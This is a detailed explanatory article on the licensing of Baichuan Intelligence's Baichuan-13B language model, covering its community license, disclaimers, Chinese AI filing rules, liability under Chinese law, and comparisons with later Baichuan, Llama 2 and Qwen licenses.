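# The Baichuan-13B Model Community License Agreement of July 2023

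## The release of Baichuan-13B and the documents that set its terms

The Beijing startup Baichuan Intelligence released the weights of its language model Baichuan-13B in July 2023 under the Baichuan-13B Model Community License Agreement (Baichuan-13B 模型社区许可协议, hereafter the community license). Researchers could use the model freely. Companies could also use it without paying, but only after Baichuan authorized them in writing. The community license is one of three documents that users of the model encounter, and the three differ in what they cover and how binding they are.

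### The company and the model

Wang Xiaochuan founded Baichuan after leaving Sogou, a Chinese search engine company he had also founded. He named OpenAI as the company to emulate, according to Maginative's news report *China's Baichuan Intelligent Technology Unveils Open-Source 13B Parameter Large Language Model*. Baichuan published its first model, Baichuan-7B, on 15 June 2023, and Baichuan-13B followed within a month. *LLMs之Baichuan*, a Chinese developer's blog post, dates the Baichuan-13B release to 11 July. This is consistent with RepositoryStats' statistics page *baichuan-inc / Baichuan-13B*, which lists 10 July as the date Baichuan created the project's code repository.

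A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model on their own machines without the developer's help. Baichuan-13B has 13,264,901,120 weights, hence the "13B". Baichuan trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which it said was 40% more than Meta had used for LLaMA-13B, the best-known open model of that size. The model works in Chinese and English and comes in two versions. Baichuan-13B-Base comes from the main training run and suits developers who want to build on it. Baichuan-13B-Chat was trained further to hold a conversation.

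The weights of the base model fill three files totaling about 26.5 gigabytes, at two bytes per number. Running them at full precision takes about 26 gigabytes of graphics memory, slightly more than a high-end gaming card such as the Nvidia 3090 has. Baichuan therefore also offered compressed versions, which store each number in eight or four bits and need 15.8 or 9.7 gigabytes. The company described the loss of quality as almost nil, which is truer of the eight-bit version than of the four-bit one. In the figures reproduced in *LLMs之Baichuan*, the base model's score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, falls from 52.4 to 51.2 with eight bits and to 47.6 with four. A small firm or a hobbyist could still run the model on hardware from an ordinary shop, so the license had to address a far wider public than research laboratories.

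### Why commercial permission was a selling point

Meta released the original LLaMA to researchers in February 2023 under a noncommercial license. On the page for its earlier model, Baichuan wrote that LLaMA's license completely prohibited commercial use and that its own license was more lenient.

Meta's ban also applied to modified copies of LLaMA, because a modified copy of someone else's weights remains subject to the terms on the original. Many of the open models that developers used in mid-2023 were such copies. Of the seven models that Baichuan compared with the new one in its benchmark tables, one was LLaMA-13B and four were derived from LLaMA weights: Vicuna-13B, Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B, Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-13B and Ziya-LLaMA-13B. A company could not lawfully use any of these five in a product.

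Baichuan had also borrowed from LLaMA, but only its architecture, which it used for Baichuan-7B. It based Baichuan-13B on Baichuan-7B but changed the method for encoding the position of words. Baichuan trained the weights itself, so Meta's license did not apply to them and Baichuan could set its own terms.

The permission was worth more to businesses that worked in Chinese than to those that worked in English, which had little to gain from Baichuan-13B except the right to use it. The model had a clear lead on C-Eval, a test in Chinese, where Baichuan-13B-Base scored 52.4, against 38.8 for the best of the LLaMA copies and 28.5 for LLaMA-13B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in English, the base model scored 51.6 and the chat model 52.1, almost the same as Vicuna-13B's 52.0.

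That advantage was brief. On 18 July 2023, a week after Baichuan's release, Meta published Llama 2 under a license that let most companies use it commercially without asking permission. By the end of the month, the trade press was presenting Baichuan-13B as a competitor to Llama 2, as in the subtitle of AI Business' *Baichuan-13B*.

### Three documents

Baichuan distributed the model on GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, where developers publish models. The terms are spread across both sites.

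| Document | Where a user finds it | What it covers | How it can bind a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache License 2.0 | GitHub | Code for running and adapting the model | As a standard copyright license |
| Community license | Two PDF files on Hugging Face | The weights | As a license, and as a contract if the user has accepted it |
| Disclaimer | Model card on Hugging Face | Use of the model in general | Not as a contract by itself |

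Apache 2.0 is a widely used open-source software license. It lets anyone use, change and sell code for any purpose if they pass on the license text and keep the existing notices. On GitHub, it covers Python scripts for a command-line demo, a web demo and fine-tuning, which means further training on a user's own data. SourcePulse's *Baichuan-13B*, a summary of the GitHub project, lists Apache 2.0 as the license for the source code and the community license as the one for use of the model.

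The community license is on Hugging Face, in the same folder as the weights. Baichuan uploaded it in Chinese (188 kilobytes) and English (201 kilobytes), and put files with the same names and sizes beside the chat model, which suggests that one agreement covers both models. No readable copy of the agreement turned up for this account, which is based on the model card, the file lists and other people's descriptions of the terms. It is therefore unclear how the agreement defines the model, and so whether it covers fine-tuned copies or the model's output. The exact rights it grants are also unknown, including whether users may pass the weights on to others, as is whether the Chinese or the English version prevails where they differ. The last point would matter to a foreign company that had read only the English version. Baichuan's later license for Baichuan 2 is a separate agreement and cannot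 settle these questions.

The model card is the description page that Hugging Face shows first to anyone who looks up the model. Baichuan names the community license there, links to both PDFs and gives an email address for commercial applications. In a disclaimer further down, the company asks users to avoid certain uses and declines responsibility for what they do with the model.

In practice, the model card was the document people consulted. On 17 July, donaldxu (2023) posted *请问怎么申请免费商用* ("How do I apply for free commercial use?") on the chat model's discussion page, asking for the right email address and the format of an application. A member of Baichuan's team replied the same day that the information was in the card, and closed the thread.

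### Which of them can bind a user

A license of this kind can bind a user in two ways. If copyright protects the material, copying it without permission is an infringement, so a user who relies on the owner's permission must follow its conditions. Otherwise the owner needs a contract, which the user must accept by signing, clicking, or acting in a way that a court would read as agreement.

Copyright is a secure basis for licensing the code, since people wrote it and copyright in software is long established. Whether copyright protects the weights is unsettled, because a training process computes them. If it does not, the community license can bind a user only as a contract, and Baichuan would have to show that the user accepted it.

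The usual way of obtaining the model makes acceptance harder to show. In the instructions reproduced in *LLMs之Baichuan*, a user installs the code from GitHub and runs a few lines of Python, which automatically download the weights from Hugging Face. None of these steps displays the community license or asks the user to agree to it. A programmer could install code licensed under Apache 2.0 and then download 26 gigabytes of weights under a different license without opening the page where Baichuan names it. Baichuan would have a stronger case against a company that had applied for written authorization, because that company could hardly deny knowing that terms existed.

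The disclaimer is a weaker source of obligations. Baichuan can edit the web page it appears on at any time, and readers do not promise anything by reading it. The disclaimer's requests would become contractual duties only if the community license repeated them or referred to the card. In a dispute, the disclaimer may still be evidence that Baichuan had warned a user about a particular use.

The natural reading is that users of Baichuan-13B must accept both Apache 2.0 and the community license, and can't choose the more generous one. Each license covers a different part of the release, and nobody can run the model without both parts. NVIDIA's *baichuan-inc / baichuan2-13b-chat* supports this reading, since it states that users of Baichuan 2, which has the same pairing of licenses, agree to Apache 2.0 and the Baichuan 2 community license together.

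The line between the licenses is less clear than the division into code and weights suggests, because the Hugging Face folder also holds several Python files, including the ones that define the model's structure and compress it. The folder contains the two PDFs but no copy of Apache 2.0, so a user cannot tell from the file list alone which license covers those scripts.

### How catalogues lost the second license

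Many developers look models up in a catalogue and filter by license instead of comparing license documents, and the layering has caused plain errors in these catalogues. LLM Reference's *Baichuan 13B*, an entry in an online model directory, lists the license as Apache 2.0, approved by the Open Source Initiative (the body that reviews open-source licenses), with commercial use permitted. It does not mention the community license, so a company that trusted it would have no reason to write to Baichuan for authorization. The entry also dates the release to 15 June 2023, the day Baichuan-7B came out, so whoever compiled it may have mixed up the two models. The directory last refreshed the entry in May 2026, almost three years after the release.

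RepositoryStats also shows "apache-2.0" next to the name Baichuan-13B. The label is correct because the page describes the GitHub repository, which contains code. But the repository has the same name as the model, so a reader who does not know that the weights are elsewhere will think the label covers the model.

Baichuan could have made the mistake less likely by recording the license in the model's metadata, which Hugging Face displays at the top of the page, where people and software can find it. The page for Baichuan-13B-Base has no license tag, and the license appears only in the body of the model card and as files in the folder. For Baichuan 2, the company entered the name of that model's community license in the metadata, with a link to the PDF.

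### The "open source" label

Baichuan advertised the model as "open-source, free, and commercially usable" and mentioned the need for official permission in the next sentence. The press mostly adopted the term "open-source". Maginative called the open-source status perhaps the model's most notable feature, while AI Business described an open-source model that companies and researchers could use "with restrictions".

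A model with such restrictions is not open source by the standard software developers normally apply, the Open Source Definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative. Two of its ten criteria bear directly on Baichuan-13B. The sixth says a license may not restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field of endeavor, such as business. The seventh says the rights must pass to everyone who receives the program, without their having to obtain a further license. Baichuan's requirement of written authorization violates the sixth because it treats business differently from research, and the seventh because the authorization is a further license. Baichuan charged nothing for the authorization, but the requirement still violates the definition because users have to ask for it.

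The GitHub code is open source, but the weights are open to download only on conditions. Baichuan was following custom when it advertised the model as open source, because in 2023 people commonly called a model open source if they could download its weights. The definition was written for software, but that matters less since October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI systems. The new definition also requires that anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission. It calls for detailed information about the training data as well, and Baichuan's model card gives little beyond the phrase "high-quality corpora".

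Some catalogues record the distinction. The European Open Source AI Index's *Baichuan* entry, which assesses Baichuan 2, lists the finished model's license as "Apache-2.0 and Community License for Baichuan2 Model". It lists the weights as available through Hugging Face and gives no information about the sources of the training data for either the base or the chat model.

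## Forbidden uses and disclaimers of liability

The community license's restrictions on use are unknown, so the disclaimer (免责声明) on the model card is the best evidence of what Baichuan wanted users to avoid. It has two short paragraphs in Chinese, one on use and one on liability, followed by an English version.

### What Baichuan asks of users

The sentences differ in force, and the verbs show by how much.

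| Subject | Chinese wording | Baichuan's English | Legal character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan has built no application on the model | 声明 | "declare" | Statement of fact |
| Activities that are illegal or harm "national social security" | 强烈呼吁 | "strongly urge" | Appeal |
| Internet services without security review and filing | 要求 | "ask" | Request or requirement |
| Following "this principle" | 希望 | "hope" | Wish |
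| Compliance of the training data | 尽我们所能 | "done our utmost" | Statement about effort |
| Problems arising from use of the model | 不承担任何责任 | "not take any responsibility" | Exclusion of liability |

"Strongly urge" sounds like the firmest of these but is legally weak, because people urge others when they lack the power to order them. Only the sentence about internet services could express a duty. Its verb, 要求, is used for both polite requests and demands, so "require" would have been as correct a translation as "ask". The Chinese sentence therefore reads as firmer than the English one. Even so, Baichuan then says only that it "hopes" users will follow the principle, and the card alone cannot bind them.

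The phrase "national social security" is a poor translation that makes an English reader think of pensions. The Chinese, 国家社会安全, means the security of the state and of society. Baichuan reused the disclaimer for Baichuan 2 and changed the English to "national / social security", which is closer. AI Business reported a warning against uses that could threaten national security, but omitted the security of society. Baichuan doesn't define either term. The concept is broad in Chinese law. The National Security Law of 2015 protects interests that include the welfare of the people and sustainable economic and social development, so a foreign developer who thinks only of espionage and weapons would underestimate the phrase's scope.

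The disclaimer mentions neither the public interest nor military use, which the separate Baichuan 2 license prohibits. Baichuan also does not specify whose law makes an activity illegal. This hardly matters while Baichuan is only appealing to users to avoid illegal activities, since they must obey the law that applies to them anyway. It would matter if the community license made lawful use a condition, because a user who broke the law would then also lose the right to use the weights.

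### The Chinese rules behind the filing request

The request about security review and filing closely follows Chinese regulation. The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法, 2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. The order is dated 10 July 2023, but the CAC published it on 13 July, two days after Baichuan released the model, and it took effect on 15 August. If the disclaimer was on the model card at release, Baichuan wrote it when only the draft of 11 April was public.

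The draft applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China. The CAC removed the word for development (研发) from the final version, as shown in Han Kun Law Offices' comparison of the two texts, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). Article 2 now covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023) wrote in *平衡与发展*, an analysis for the same firm, that this greatly reduced the compliance burden at the development stage. It also reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI only internally.

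This history probably explains why the disclaimer opens with a statement that Baichuan's team has built no application on the model, "whether on iOS, Android, the web, or any other platform". Baichuan gives no reason for the statement, but a company that develops a model without using it to serve anyone has a good argument that neither version of the rules applies to it.

Article 22 defines a provider as an organization or individual that offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). If Baichuan had offered Baichuan-13B through such an interface, it would have been a provider, with all of a provider's duties. Instead it published the weights, and other people run the computers that generate the text. The definition does not mention publishing weights, and the natural reading is that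 whoever downloads the model and opens a service with it is the provider.

Under Article 4, providers and their users must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security, damages the country's image or undermines social stability, among other prohibited categories. Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible for the model's answers as a producer of online content. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities.

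Baichuan's request most likely refers to the duty in Article 17, which applies to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力), meaning services that can influence public opinion or move people to act together. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Baichuan wrote 安全审查 (security review), a term Chinese law uses for procedures such as the screening of foreign investment, while Article 17 uses 安全评估 (security assessment). Since Baichuan put the term next to "filing" and applied it to internet services, it almost certainly meant the assessment.

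#### Filing rules already in force at the release

The filing duty predates the Interim Measures, whose Article 17 refers to the Provisions on Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定), in force since 1 March 2022. Despite their name, the Provisions also cover algorithms that generate content. A provider whose service can influence public opinion must file within ten working days of launching it. The filing includes the provider's name, the type of service and algorithm, and a self-assessment report on the algorithm. Baichuan's request therefore had a legal basis on the day of the release.

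Baichuan itself may have a filing duty under the provisions on deep synthesis (深度合成, the regulator's term for machine-generated text, images, audio and video), which took effect on 10 January 2023. The provisions extend this duty from service providers to "technical supporters", the organizations that supply such services with technology. Whether publishing weights for anyone to download makes a company a technical supporter is debatable. Baichuan would say that it has no relationship with the services that use its weights, but this is harder to maintain when it has given a company written authorization.

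#### Filing in 2026

Since 2023 the CAC has built a public register of generative AI services. It had 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245 (CAC, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The regulator appears to read "public opinion attributes" broadly, given how many services are on the register.

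Applications that directly call an already filed model can use a simpler procedure called registration (登记), which local offices of the CAC handle. The number of registered applications rose from 435 at the end of 2025 to 955 at the end of October 2026, and registrations are now growing slightly faster than filings. Applications already online must show the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, either in a prominent place or on the product page.

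This scheme does not clearly cover services built on downloaded weights. The CAC says registration is for applications that call a filed model "through an API interface or other means" (通过API接口或其他方式), which might include running an unmodified copy. A company that has fine-tuned its copy would have difficulty arguing that it is directly calling the filed model, and would probably need a full filing.

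### What the disclaimer shifts to the user

In the second paragraph, Baichuan disclaims responsibility for "any issues" arising from use of the model, including data security, public opinion risks, and harm that results when people mislead, misuse, spread or improperly exploit the model. A user can "mislead" a model by wording a question so that the model gives an answer its developer tried to prevent. "Public opinion risks" (公共舆论风险) would be an unusual item in an American license. In China, the term refers to a familiar danger for internet companies, that a product will give a politically unacceptable answer that then spreads.

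On content, the disclaimer mostly confirms the Interim Measures, which already make the provider of a public service responsible for it. The disclaimer has more practical effect on training data. Baichuan writes that it did its utmost to ensure that the data complied with the rules, but that unforeseeable problems may remain. Article 7 of the Measures requires a provider to use data and foundation models "from lawful sources", and Article 19 requires it to explain the source, scale and type of the training data if inspectors ask. A company that downloaded Baichuan-13B can report that the model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, but very little else. The company is answerable for a training process that only Baichuan can describe, and the disclaimer does not oblige Baichuan to help.

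Chinese contract law limits such an exclusion, even if the community license contains the same words. Article 506 of the Civil Code voids any clause that excludes liability for injuring the other party, or for causing them property loss deliberately or through gross negligence. Baichuan could thus exclude liability for an ordinary mistake in selecting data, but not for a serious defect that it knew about and concealed.

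The Code also restricts standard terms, which one party drafts for repeated use and does not negotiate. A license that everyone downloads in the same form is a clear example. Article 496 requires the drafter to draw attention, in a reasonable way, to terms that limit its liability. If it doesn't, the other party can argue that those terms never became part of the contract. Article 497 voids standard terms that unreasonably relieve the drafter of liability. The prominent disclaimer on the model card would help Baichuan show that it gave notice, although a programmer who downloads the weights from the command line may never see the card.

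Baichuan's strongest counterargument is that it charged nothing for the model. Under Article 662 of China's Civil Code, a donor is generally not liable for defects in a gift unless the donor deliberately hid them or guaranteed that there were none. A license is not a gift of property, but when the Code has no rules for a type of contract, courts may apply the rules for the most similar type. A court would probably find it reasonable for the developer of a free model to refuse liability for its users' business losses.

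The exclusion does not bind regulators or people who never agreed to it. If the training data contained someone's private information or copyrighted book, that person can sue Baichuan regardless of what it told its users. Under Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company whose handling of personal information harms someone must compensate them unless it proves that it was not at fault. Baichuan anticipates that defense by saying it did its utmost, but it would need evidence of what it did to the data.

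### An example: a public chatbot without filing

Suppose a company in Chengdu downloads Baichuan-13B-Chat in September 2023 and puts it on a website where anyone in China can pay to ask it questions. The company has not carried out a security assessment, filed anything or written to Baichuan.

The company is a provider. If its chatbot can influence public opinion, as the CAC would probably find, the company breaches Article 17 on the first day and the provisions on algorithmic recommendation ten working days later. It has also ignored Baichuan's request about filing, which is not in itself a breach. But by charging customers without written authorization, it has used the weights outside the terms of the community license. This could cause further trouble with the regulator, since a company with no right to use a model commercially may struggle to show that the model came "from a lawful source".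 The Interim Measures do not define the phrase, so this last step is an inference.

If a company's chatbot gives an answer that Article 4 prohibits, the company is responsible for it as a content producer. Baichuan is not the provider and can point out that it warned against this use. A customer who deliberately extracted the answer may also have breached Article 4.

Any user can complain to the authorities under Article 18. The CAC, the police and other agencies can inspect the service and impose penalties under Article 21, starting with those in existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws have no penalty, officials can warn the company, criticize it publicly and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) noted that the CAC had removed the draft's provisions for fines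 and for ending a service permanently. Other rules still allow fines, such as the provisions on algorithmic recommendation, under which a provider that refuses to file can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Baichuan could sue the company over the missing authorization, and anyone the chatbot defamed could also sue it.

With small changes to the facts, the duty to file and the need for Baichuan's authorization come apart.

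| Use of the model | Assessment and filing | Written authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Paid chatbot for the public in China | Required | Required |
| Student's free chatbot for the public in China | Required | Probably not |
| Tool for a Chinese company's own staff | Not required | Probably |
| Paid chatbot only for users outside China | Not required | Required |

The student must file because the definition of a provider includes individuals, whether or not they make money. The uncertain entries in the last column depend on how the community license defines commercial use. If a foreign company lets people in China use its chatbot, the Interim Measures apply, and under Article 20 the CAC can have the service blocked.

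### Enforcement after the download

Once someone has downloaded the weights, Baichuan has no technical means of enforcing any of its terms. The model runs without contacting Baichuan, so the company cannot see how anyone uses it or switch it off. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers, by contrast, can see what customers ask and close their accounts.

Removing the files from Hugging Face would stop new downloads from that site but would not affect existing copies or end distribution elsewhere. Cyzone's *百川-13B 预训练*, a Chinese copy of the model card, gives instructions for downloading the same weights from ModelScope, a model-sharing site run by Alibaba. In May 2026, Hugging Face still counted 1,257 downloads of the base model in a month. It also listed 31 Spaces, small web applications hosted by its users, as using the model. Any of them could be the kind of internet service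 Baichuan had in mind.

Users can also alter the model cheaply. Cyzone reproduces a fine-tuning script for Baichuan-13B that needs 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an ordinary gaming card can provide. By fine-tuning on suitable examples, a user could weaken any caution Baichuan had trained into the chat model. The base model never had that training. If someone then offers the altered model under another name, Baichuan can see only its answers and may struggle to prove where the weights came from.

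Baichuan could sue a company with a known name and address, but it might recover little money. Contract damages compensate for loss, and Baichuan loses no fee when someone uses a free model without permission. A court order to stop the use would be more helpful. If copyright protects the weights, Baichuan might recover more, because Chinese courts can award between 500 yuan and 5 million yuan in copyright cases where the loss is hard to calculate.

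The filing request is easier to police than the others because the state helps enforce it. Anyone can look for a chatbot's filing number on its product page and check it against the CAC's register, whereas Baichuan cannot tell from outside whether a chatbot harms society. The regulator can also suspend a service without proving who owns the weights or whether the operator accepted a license, but only if the service reaches the public in China. If someone runs the model privately or only for users abroad, Baichuan would have to discover the use itself and then sue, possibly in a foreign court.

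## Commercial permission and the changes from Baichuan-7B to Baichuan 2

Baichuan required companies to get permission for commercial use of all the models it released for download in the summer of 2023. For Baichuan-7B and Baichuan-13B, as far as its public pages show, a company only had to write to Baichuan and get its approval. For Baichuan 2, Baichuan also limited how many users an applicant could have, excluded some kinds of business and asked for documents.

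### Applying to use Baichuan-13B

On the model card, Baichuan asks commercial users to apply by email for the written authorization. They may use the model for free only after "receiving official commercial permission", so a company that applied and got no reply would have no right to put the model in a product.

The card sets no deadline for a reply and gives no criteria for approval, so Baichuan could refuse a competitor or leave a small firm waiting without breaking a published promise. A company would not need the reply on signed and stamped paper, because an email counts as written form under Article 469 of China's Civil Code if its contents can be shown and retrieved later.

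The model card also doesn't list any application documents, and Baichuan's team gave no further details when a user asked that July. The agreement may contain a form, as the Baichuan 2 license does, but neither this nor its definition of commercial use has been verified. That definition would determine, for example, whether a company may test the model on its own data before applying.

Baichuan published no standard terms for commercial permission, so a company's rights depended largely on what Baichuan wrote back. A one-line approval would leave it unclear whether the company could use the model in a second product, whether it could use fine-tuned copies, and whether the permission ever expired. Authorization was free, but companies had to wait for it. A startup could spend months building on the model and then learn that it could not sell the result.

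### The terms of Baichuan-7B

Baichuan had used much the same procedure for Baichuan-7B a month earlier, but had made it harder to find. On that model's Hugging Face card, Baichuan advertises a "more lenient open-source license" than LLaMA's that allows commercial use, and does not mention permission. In the GitHub README, Baichuan tells anyone who wants to use the model or its derivatives commercially to contact the licensor, register, and apply for written authorization.

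The comparison with LLaMA was accurate, since a company could at least ask Baichuan for permission. But someone who read only the Hugging Face page would reasonably have concluded that permission was not needed. For Baichuan-13B, the company put the condition on the model card itself, in both languages. The July terms were clearer than the June ones in this respect, and there is no sign that they were stricter.

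The same README links to models that other developers had made from Baichuan-7B, including two that fireballoon, a Hugging Face user, had fine-tuned on conversations and other data. Because of the reference to derivatives, a company that wanted to sell a product based on either of fireballoon's models would have needed Baichuan's authorization, even if it had dealt only with fireballoon. The Baichuan-13B card does not mention derivatives, so whether commercial use of that model's derivatives required authorization depends on the agreement.

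Neither the card nor the README for Baichuan-7B has a disclaimer about state security, filing or liability like the one for Baichuan-13B. The card lists "production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" and irresponsible or harmful uses as out of scope. It also warns that the model can get facts wrong and may produce lewd or biased text. Baichuan appears to have borrowed these passages, since the first matches the card of Falcon-7B, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and the second matches the card of MPT-7B, from the American company MosaicML. Both models appear in Baichuan's benchmark tables.

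Within four weeks, Baichuan went from standard Western warnings to a text written with Chinese regulators in mind. The reason may be that Baichuan-13B included a chat model, which anyone could offer to the public within hours, while Baichuan-7B was only a base model. Regulation alone does not explain the change, because the CAC had published its draft rules in April, before either release.

The Baichuan-7B license could still contain its own security terms, but its clauses are unverified. Baichuan uploaded it as a Chinese and an English PDF, titled "License Agreement" without the word "community".

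### What the Baichuan 2 license added

Baichuan released Baichuan 2 on 6 September 2023, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Baichuan launches two AI-powered open-source LLMs* (Fan, 2023) reported that the company aimed to promote commercial applications of language models and that businesses could use the new models for free. The Chinese text of the license describes commercial use in considerably more cautious terms.

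The license grants a right to noncommercial use that Baichuan can revoke. Even a laboratory that complies with the license therefore has no guarantee that it can keep using the model, although the model card describes all versions as "fully open to academic research". The license prohibits military use, illegal use and use that harms the public interest. It also sets duties on personal information, contains a clause on reporting violations to the authorities and requires a "Baichuan Inside" label. Chinese law governs the agreement and disputes go to Chinese courts, so a foreign company would have to defend itself in China.

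Users must also indemnify Baichuan, which means covering certain losses it suffers because of them. This goes further than the disclaimers on the model cards. Suppose a company's chatbot defames someone, who then sues Baichuan. A disclaimer stops the company from blaming Baichuan for the company's losses, but Baichuan still has to pay for its own defense. With an indemnity, Baichuan can try to recover that cost from the company.

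The license also defines model derivatives broadly, to include both modified copies of Baichuan 2 and models trained on its outputs to match its performance. If a developer put 100,000 questions to Baichuan 2 and trained a different model on the answers for this purpose, the new model would be a derivative even though it contained none of Baichuan's weights. Baichuan would have to enforce this mainly through contract, since copyright in the weights, if it exists, would hardly extend to a model that copies none of them.

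#### Who may apply

An annex to the license sets out the application for commercial use. Individuals cannot apply, so a freelance programmer with a paid app would first have to set up a company. Applicants must state the company's size, its number of daily active users and whether it provides software or cloud services, and must attach a business license and identity papers.

On the model card, Baichuan tells applicants to confirm that they meet three conditions before they apply:

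- Their services or products, and those of their affiliates, have fewer than 1 million DAU.
- Neither they nor their affiliates are software service providers or cloud service providers.
- They will not pass the commercial license on to third parties without Baichuan's permission.

The user limit applies to a company's products in general, whether or not they use Baichuan 2. A bank with 5 million daily users of its payment app would exceed the limit even if it wanted the model only for sorting letters from customers. The Chinese text refers to a daily average, which the English omits. It is unclear in both versions whether a company with several products should add up their users.

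"Software service provider" (软件服务提供商) is harder to apply. Read literally, it excludes most startups that want to build a product on a language model. Baichuan may have meant only companies that resell access to the model, but the card does not define the term.

The legal status of the conditions is uncertain because they appear on the card, while the license's form only includes questions about the first two. An applicant with 2 million DAU could fill in the form truthfully without breaching the license. The card suggests that Baichuan would reject the application, but the company can make exceptions. It has probably made at least one, since NVIDIA, which sells software and cloud services, lists the Baichuan 2 chat model in its catalogue.

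Successful applicants receive a "non-exclusive, global, non-transferable, non-sublicensable, revocable" copyright license. They can use the model anywhere in the world, but cannot transfer the license to a buyer along with the product or extend it to their customers. Revocability is the most serious weakness for a business, because Baichuan could withdraw permission after the company had built a product around the model. The card includes no notice period and no rule for companies that grow past 1 million daily active users after approval.

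Baichuan did not publish its reasons for the new conditions, but it had a better model to protect. Baichuan2-13B-Base scored 58.1 on C-Eval and 59.2 on MMLU, about six and eight points higher than its predecessor. Baichuan was also starting to sell access to its models. Later in September 2023 it began offering a larger model, Baichuan2-53B, through a paid API, which it advertised at the top of a later version of the Baichuan 2 model card. A cloud company that rented out Baichuan 2 would have competed with that business using Baichuan's own free weights.

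#### Several copies of the license

Baichuan placed a Chinese PDF and an English PDF of the Baichuan 2 terms in the folder for the 13B chat model. The model card links to another Chinese PDF, with a slightly different name, in the folder for the 7B base model. It is unverified whether all these texts agree.

The links are also confusing for foreign users. The page's metadata links to an English PDF of the license, but the card's English instruction to comply with the license links to the Chinese one.

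### The three licenses compared

"Unverified" in the table means that only the text of the agreement could settle the point.

| | Baichuan-7B | Baichuan-13B | Baichuan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2023 | 15 June | 11 July | 6 September |
| Academic research | No application mentioned | Free | Free, but revocable |
| Commercial use | Registration and written authorization | Written authorization | Application with documents, then a revocable license |
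| Fee for commercial use | Unverified | None | None |
| User limit | None on card or README; license unverified | None on card; license unverified | Under 1 million DAU (card) |
| Excluded applicants | Unverified | Unverified | Individuals (annex); software and cloud providers (card) |
| Commercial use of derivatives | Needs authorization | Unverified | Needs authorization |
| Military use | Unverified | Unverified | Prohibited |
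| Security disclaimer | None on card or README; license unverified | On card | On card |
| Indemnity | Unverified | Unverified | Required |
| Governing law | Unverified | Unverified | Chinese |

### Four users, and the thresholds of Llama 2 and Qwen

Other developers also restricted commercial use in 2023, but mostly with a user threshold. Meta's license for Llama 2 required a company to request permission only if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release. Alibaba set the threshold at 100 million for its first open Qwen model, released in August 2023. The licenses themselves gave companies below these thresholds the right to use the models, although Alibaba also invited commercial users to fill in a form.

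A university lab that studies how language models handle Chinese idioms could use any of the five models. It would have had to accept Meta's license before downloading Llama 2, but Baichuan did not require this step for its models. Baichuan 2 was in one way the company's most generous release for this kind of research, because it included 11 intermediate versions of the 7B model, saved at points between about 0.2 and 2.4 trillion tokens of training, so that researchers could follow how the model's abilities developed. If the lab later turned its work into a paid app, it would need authorization to use any of the Baichuan models.

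Baichuan seems to have had in mind customers such as a firm with 20,000 daily users. Such a firm had to apply for permission to use any of the three models commercially, and for Baichuan 2 it also had to submit documents. Whether it could get permission for Baichuan 2 depends on its business. A language school that adds a practice chatbot to its courses meets the conditions on the model card, but a startup that sells the same chatbot to schools by subscription may not, because it may count as a software service provider. Either could have used Llama 2 or Qwen without waiting for approval.

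An app with 2 million daily users could apply for commercial permission for Baichuan-7B and Baichuan-13B, since no user limit appears on their public pages. It fails the first condition for Baichuan 2, which sets a limit of 1 million daily active users. Alibaba's and Meta's thresholds would not affect it, because even if entirely different people opened the app each day, it would have at most 62 million users in a 31-day month. By the same calculation, a company at Baichuan's limit has at most 31 million monthly users, so Alibaba's threshold was at least three times as high as Baichuan's, and Meta's was more than 22 times as high.

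A cloud host that wants to rent the model to its customers could ask for permission to use Baichuan-7B or Baichuan-13B, but it would need to make sure the authorization covered those customers. The Baichuan 2 terms exclude the host as a cloud provider, and its plan may also require sublicensing, which the third condition forbids. Meta and Alibaba allowed companies below their thresholds to host their models. Tencent, whose messaging app WeChat has more than a billion monthly users, would have had to ask Meta and Alibaba for permission as well.

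Nearly every company could still use Llama 2 if Meta never answered its email, but if Baichuan stopped answering, no new company could lawfully start using its models commercially. That is a real risk with a startup's old releases, which people keep downloading for years. Hugging Face has counted 21,810 downloads of Baichuan-7B in a single month.

Baichuan's system allowed it to learn who was using its models, turn companies away, and build relationships with possible customers for its paid services. A threshold gives a developer none of these advantages for the great majority of users. Meta and Alibaba were also less permissive in one respect, because both prohibited using their models' output to improve competing language models. The Baichuan 2 license instead treats a model trained to match Baichuan 2's performance as a derivative, which a company can at least apply to use.

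### Later Baichuan models and the spread of MIT terms

Baichuan still used its own license for Baichuan-M1-14B, a medical model it released in January 2025. It released the weights of two later medical models, Baichuan-M2 (August 2025) and Baichuan-M3 (January 2026), under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone, including cloud hosts, use them commercially without asking for permission.

Baichuan built M2 and M3 on Qwen models, which Alibaba had released under Apache 2.0. Baichuan chose the same license for M2 and M3, although Apache 2.0 would have let it put different terms on its own modifications. The choice does not affect the older models, so companies still need written authorization for Baichuan-13B.

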